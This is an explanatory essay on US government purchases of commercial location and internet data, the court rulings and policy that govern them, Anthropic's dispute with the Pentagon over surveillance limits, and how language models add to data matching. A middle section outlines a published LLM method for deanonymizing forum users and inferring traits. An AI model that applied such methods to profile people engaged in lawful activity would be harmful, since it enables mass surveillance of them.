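The final customer often gets a search tool instead of a data file. An analyst draws a boundary on a map, lists the phones that were inside it on a certain day and traces where one of them went before or afterwards. If the phone spends its nights at one address and its working days at another, public records will often reveal the user's name. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four records of place and time were enough to distinguish 95% of them from all the others.

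Internet-traffic records come from network operators, so a user can't avoid them by choosing different apps. Operators log which internet address contacted which other address, when, and how much data passed between them. Security companies gather these logs to trace hackers, and they also sell access to them. The logs don't contain messages, but a connection to a clinic's or political party's website can still be revealing.

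### Known purchases

The Department of Defense acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists the purchases that journalists and members of Congress have revealed. In 2020 the technology site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from consumer apps, and that the apps supplying the military included a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

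Motherboard described two separate ways the military obtained data, which later accounts often treat as one. Special Operations Command had bought a search tool called Locate X for use overseas. The prayer app Muslim Pro sent its data to a different broker, X-Mode, which sold to defence contractors and through them to the military. Muslim Pro then said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode. Nobody has shown that the military used the app's data to find a particular person, so its value as intelligence is unknown. The data covers people selected by religion, which is almost useless for judging whether they are a threat.

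In a memo to Senator Ron Wyden, which The New York Times reported in January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it received smartphone locations from around the world, including the United States. It moved the American records into a separate database, which staff could search only with special permission, and they had received that permission five times in two and a half years. If that count was complete, the agency used the data with restraint, but it had set these limits itself and could relax them without asking a court.

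Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of worldwide internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The data sometimes included people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it buys traffic logs, including logs of purely domestic connections, but not the contents. It said it used the logs for cybersecurity.

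Cybersecurity is probably the best justification for any of these purchases. A foreign hacker may route an attack on a defence company through a hijacked computer in Ohio, and purchased logs can show where the connection came from. Investigators cannot easily get a warrant for that computer before they know which one it is. This argument is much harder to apply to a record of who visited a mosque.

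### Premise: paying people to go and look

Premise, a San Francisco company, pays people to collect information with their phones. Most of its users do small errands in developing countries, such as photographing a shop or noting food prices. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2021 that the company had earned at least $5 million from US military work since 2017, and that its users did not always know whom they were working for.

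In 2019 Premise prepared a proposal for American special forces in Afghanistan. It offered to measure the effect of US information campaigns, map places such as mosques, banks and internet cafés, and secretly record mobile and wi-fi signals across 100 square kilometres. The tasks should "safeguard true intent", according to the proposal. Another company document described how Premise could ask users to count bus stops or cash machines so that they walked around an area while their phones recorded signals in the background. Even an honest description of the counting task would not have told users its real purpose.

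Premise's chief executive at the time, Maury Blackman, argued that gathering such data was not intelligence work because anyone with a phone could see the same things. That is reasonable for a photograph of a bank, but less convincing for signals that users didn't know their phones were recording. The argument also leaves out the danger to the people who collect the data. One Afghan user told the newspaper that he had seen tasks to photograph Shia mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked. He didn't do them because he suspected spying.

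Unlike ePPO users, Premise users may not know which side they are helping. Under Schmitt's exception for unwitting helpers, this might preserve their legal protection, but that protection is unlikely to help a user whom a militant catches photographing a mosque. Secrecy about clients can also endanger users who are falsely suspected. In February 2022, as Russian forces invaded, Ukraine's military accused Premise users of collecting targets for Russia. The company denied it and suspended its work in Ukraine.

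Unlike with most tips, a client who pays for collection can choose the place and send several people who don't know of one another. The client can then check their photographs, with times and positions attached, against each other. But a user who earns a few cents per task has a reason to rush it or fake it.

### Why the government buys without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to search someone's home or papers. Starting in the 1970s, courts held that people lost this protection for information they gave to a third party, such as a bank or telephone company.

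In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, holding that the government needed a warrant to demand seven days of location records from a phone company. The Court reasoned that such records could reveal a great deal about a person's life and that phone users had little choice about creating them.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that geofence warrants are Fourth Amendment searches. After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been near the building. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the police had sought only two hours of data. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning on Google's location history, but the court disagreed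 by six votes to three. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not surrender private information "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", while Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

The justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026), so the ruling did not make the search illegal.

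Neither ruling addressed the purchase of data. The government argues that *Carpenter* limits what it can force a company to hand over, so the ruling does not apply when a broker sells data willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden this in 2021. Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, later added that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that foreign adversaries and private companies could buy just as easily.

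*Chatrie* supports both sides of the dispute over purchased data. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the court's statement that a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy "in records about his cell phone's location". If the right belongs to the person, it is hard to see why a company's willingness to sell the records should end it. But the court also wrote that police had intruded on this right when they "demand[ed] the information", and a government lawyer can point out that buying information is not demanding it.

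Consent will likely also be disputed. Brokers say users agreed to share their location when they accepted an app's terms. That argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, because Chatrie had opted in to Google's service and still won. But a court could distinguish agreeing to let Google store data from agreeing to let an app sell it, at least if the terms were clear.

None of this does much to protect people outside the United States. The Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad, so a prayer-app user in Karachi would gain nothing even if courts required a warrant for every purchase of Americans' data.

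### A framework without definitions

In its 2024 policy framework for commercially available information, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asks intelligence agencies to give extra protection to "sensitive" data. A dataset is sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a "de minimis" (trivially small) volume of data on Americans' activities that establish a pattern of life over an extended period.

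The framework does not define these quantities. For example, an agency might buy the locations of 50 million phones, of which 1% belong to Americans. Lawyers could disagree about whether that volume is substantial, since it covers 500,000 Americans but 99% of the phones are foreign. Just Security also criticises the framework for failing to list location data as sensitive, although *Carpenter* had already identified it as such.

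The "extended period" also now looks out of date. After *Chatrie*, police conduct a search if they demand a record of someone's movements on one afternoon from a phone or technology company. That record could show that the person visited a psychiatrist and then a political rally, but it would not establish a pattern of life.

For sensitive data, each agency chooses which of the framework's suggested controls to apply, such as restricting access, requiring written justification and deleting information about Americans. The framework is addressed to intelligence agencies, and Special Operations Command is a combat command, so some of the best-known purchases may fall outside it.

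The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. In April 2026 the privacy group EPIC endorsed two other bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argued that Congress should close the gap before renewing Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and "incidentally" collect those of Americans who talk to them.

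### Anthropic's limits and "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military began using Claude on its classified systems. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), one of these was the Maven Smart System, which sifts information from satellites, drones, social media and data brokers to find people and objects of interest. So a language model was already connected to a system that takes in purchased data, which is the combination at issue in the dispute. Which purchased records Claude had analysed, if any, is not public.

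Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

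On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The Pentagon's technology chief argued that a contractual ban on mass surveillance was unnecessary because law and Pentagon policy already forbid it. Another objection was that a company that writes its own limits might interpret them differently from the Pentagon. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, so a commander could discover the disagreement in the middle of an operation. Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and many people who dislike his methods might agree that generals should answer to elected officials instead of a software company.

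Amodei replied that the law does not cover the activity that worried him. He argued that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. According to a New York Times report cited by Scott, the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, "such as geolocation and web browsing data".

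The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore both accept the sentence "mass surveillance of Americans is illegal" and mean different things by it. The Pentagon does not count lawful purchases of data as surveillance, but Anthropic evidently did, at least when software analysed the data in bulk. Anthropic's objection had limits, however. Scott also mentions a New Yorker report that the company was willing to let Claude analyse data collected under Section 702, which contains Americans' communications.

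### Opposite rulings in San Francisco and Washington

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

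On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but may not punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere.

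On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

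The litigation is about how the government may treat a supplier. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy the same data and analyse it with someone else's model.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI is among the companies that have said their deals ban mass domestic surveillance. How much such a ban adds to existing law depends largely on whether it covers purchased data. Having eight suppliers also makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's consent, which was presumably one of its aims.

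### What language models add to data matching

Intelligence agencies combined datasets long before language models existed. Older programs mostly join records that share an identifier. If a phone number appears in both a list of visa applicants and a list of calls, the program links the two entries. US immigration officers have used FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool, to connect government and commercial records this way. Records are much harder to link when a person uses a different name and number in each dataset.

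Language models can also work with ordinary writing, such as forum posts, interview transcripts and field reports, without anyone first sorting it into columns. This saves a lot of labour, since an analyst who spent one hour reading each person's writing would need about 500 working years to cover a million people.

Language models can also identify people by reading what they write, without a shared identifier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tried to match anonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Their program used a language model to extract clues, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby, then searched for profiles with similar clues and had a model compare the best candidates. In their most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches at a precision of 90%, while the best method without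 a language model found almost none. If 1,000 people had a match to find, the method would identify about 680 correctly and make 76 wrong identifications.

A real search could do worse than the test, because the researchers built the test from people whose accounts they could link, and a larger population contains more people with the same job, city and hobby. But an intelligence agency could add purchased location data, which would rule out many of the wrong candidates.

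The researchers also re-identified some people in a published set of interviews from which names and other details had been redacted. This undermines one of the controls in the 2024 framework. Even after an agency deletes names and phone numbers from its data, a model could recognise some of the Americans in it from what remains.

The third change is that analysts can search for people with a particular characteristic. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues, tested whether language models could infer details such as location, income and sex from the posts of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and models have improved a great deal since then. Just Security cites other studies in which models inferred political views from text that did not state them. It gives the hypothetical example of an analyst asking who in a dataset is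 likely to attend a protest against immigration raids or organise a rally against abortion.

Base rates limit the value of such a search. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million are organising protests, and a model detects 85% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 850 organisers and 49,950 other people, so only about one in 60 of those flagged would be an organiser. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. Among results labelled "90% certain", an analyst would expect one in ten to be wrong, but four or more might be.

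Better models would reduce these errors, but the main problem is that even the 850 correct names would belong to people engaged in lawful politics, like many of the people in TALON and in the Army's files from the Vietnam War. Those programmes needed agents at meetings or officers who forwarded emails. With a language model and a purchased dataset, one analyst could produce a comparable list in an afternoon.

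The same tools have legitimate uses. An analyst could search foreign forum posts for people who describe troop movements, or find that two anonymous accounts selling weapons belong to one person. HAYSTAC's movement detectors would also be more useful if a model could check local news for the reason a road was empty, such as a football match. But there are no public figures for how accurately the military's language models analyse purchased data. The Brennan Center's figures for Maven are for image recognition. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

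### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also requires them to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

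This is plainly a response to the Anthropic dispute. It makes limits on surveillance harder for a supplier to enforce, so more depends on the government's own rules. The memorandum prohibits using AI to censor free speech or to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

Commentators disagree about the value of the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it among several new restraints. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* credits the memorandum with treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses it of paying lip service to civil liberties. EPIC's view is more convincing on purchased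 data, because the ban forbids only what the law already forbids, and the government believes that its purchases are lawful.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had prohibited some uses outright, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Agencies could waive other safeguards if they created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The new memorandum does not mention the separate 2024 framework for purchased data.

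The memorandum called for a replacement policy within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It assigned the work to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems. The policy was to cover how agencies may use AI in those systems, including reporting requirements. The government does not appear to have published one by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the policy privately, since the memorandum doesn't require publication and calls for a classified annex. People outside the government therefore cannot tell which rules now apply when a model analyses purchased data about Americans.

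A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may provide some answers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that the task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027. Clayton's office issued the 2024 framework, so it could presumably define "substantial" and "extended period" without waiting for Congress or the courts.
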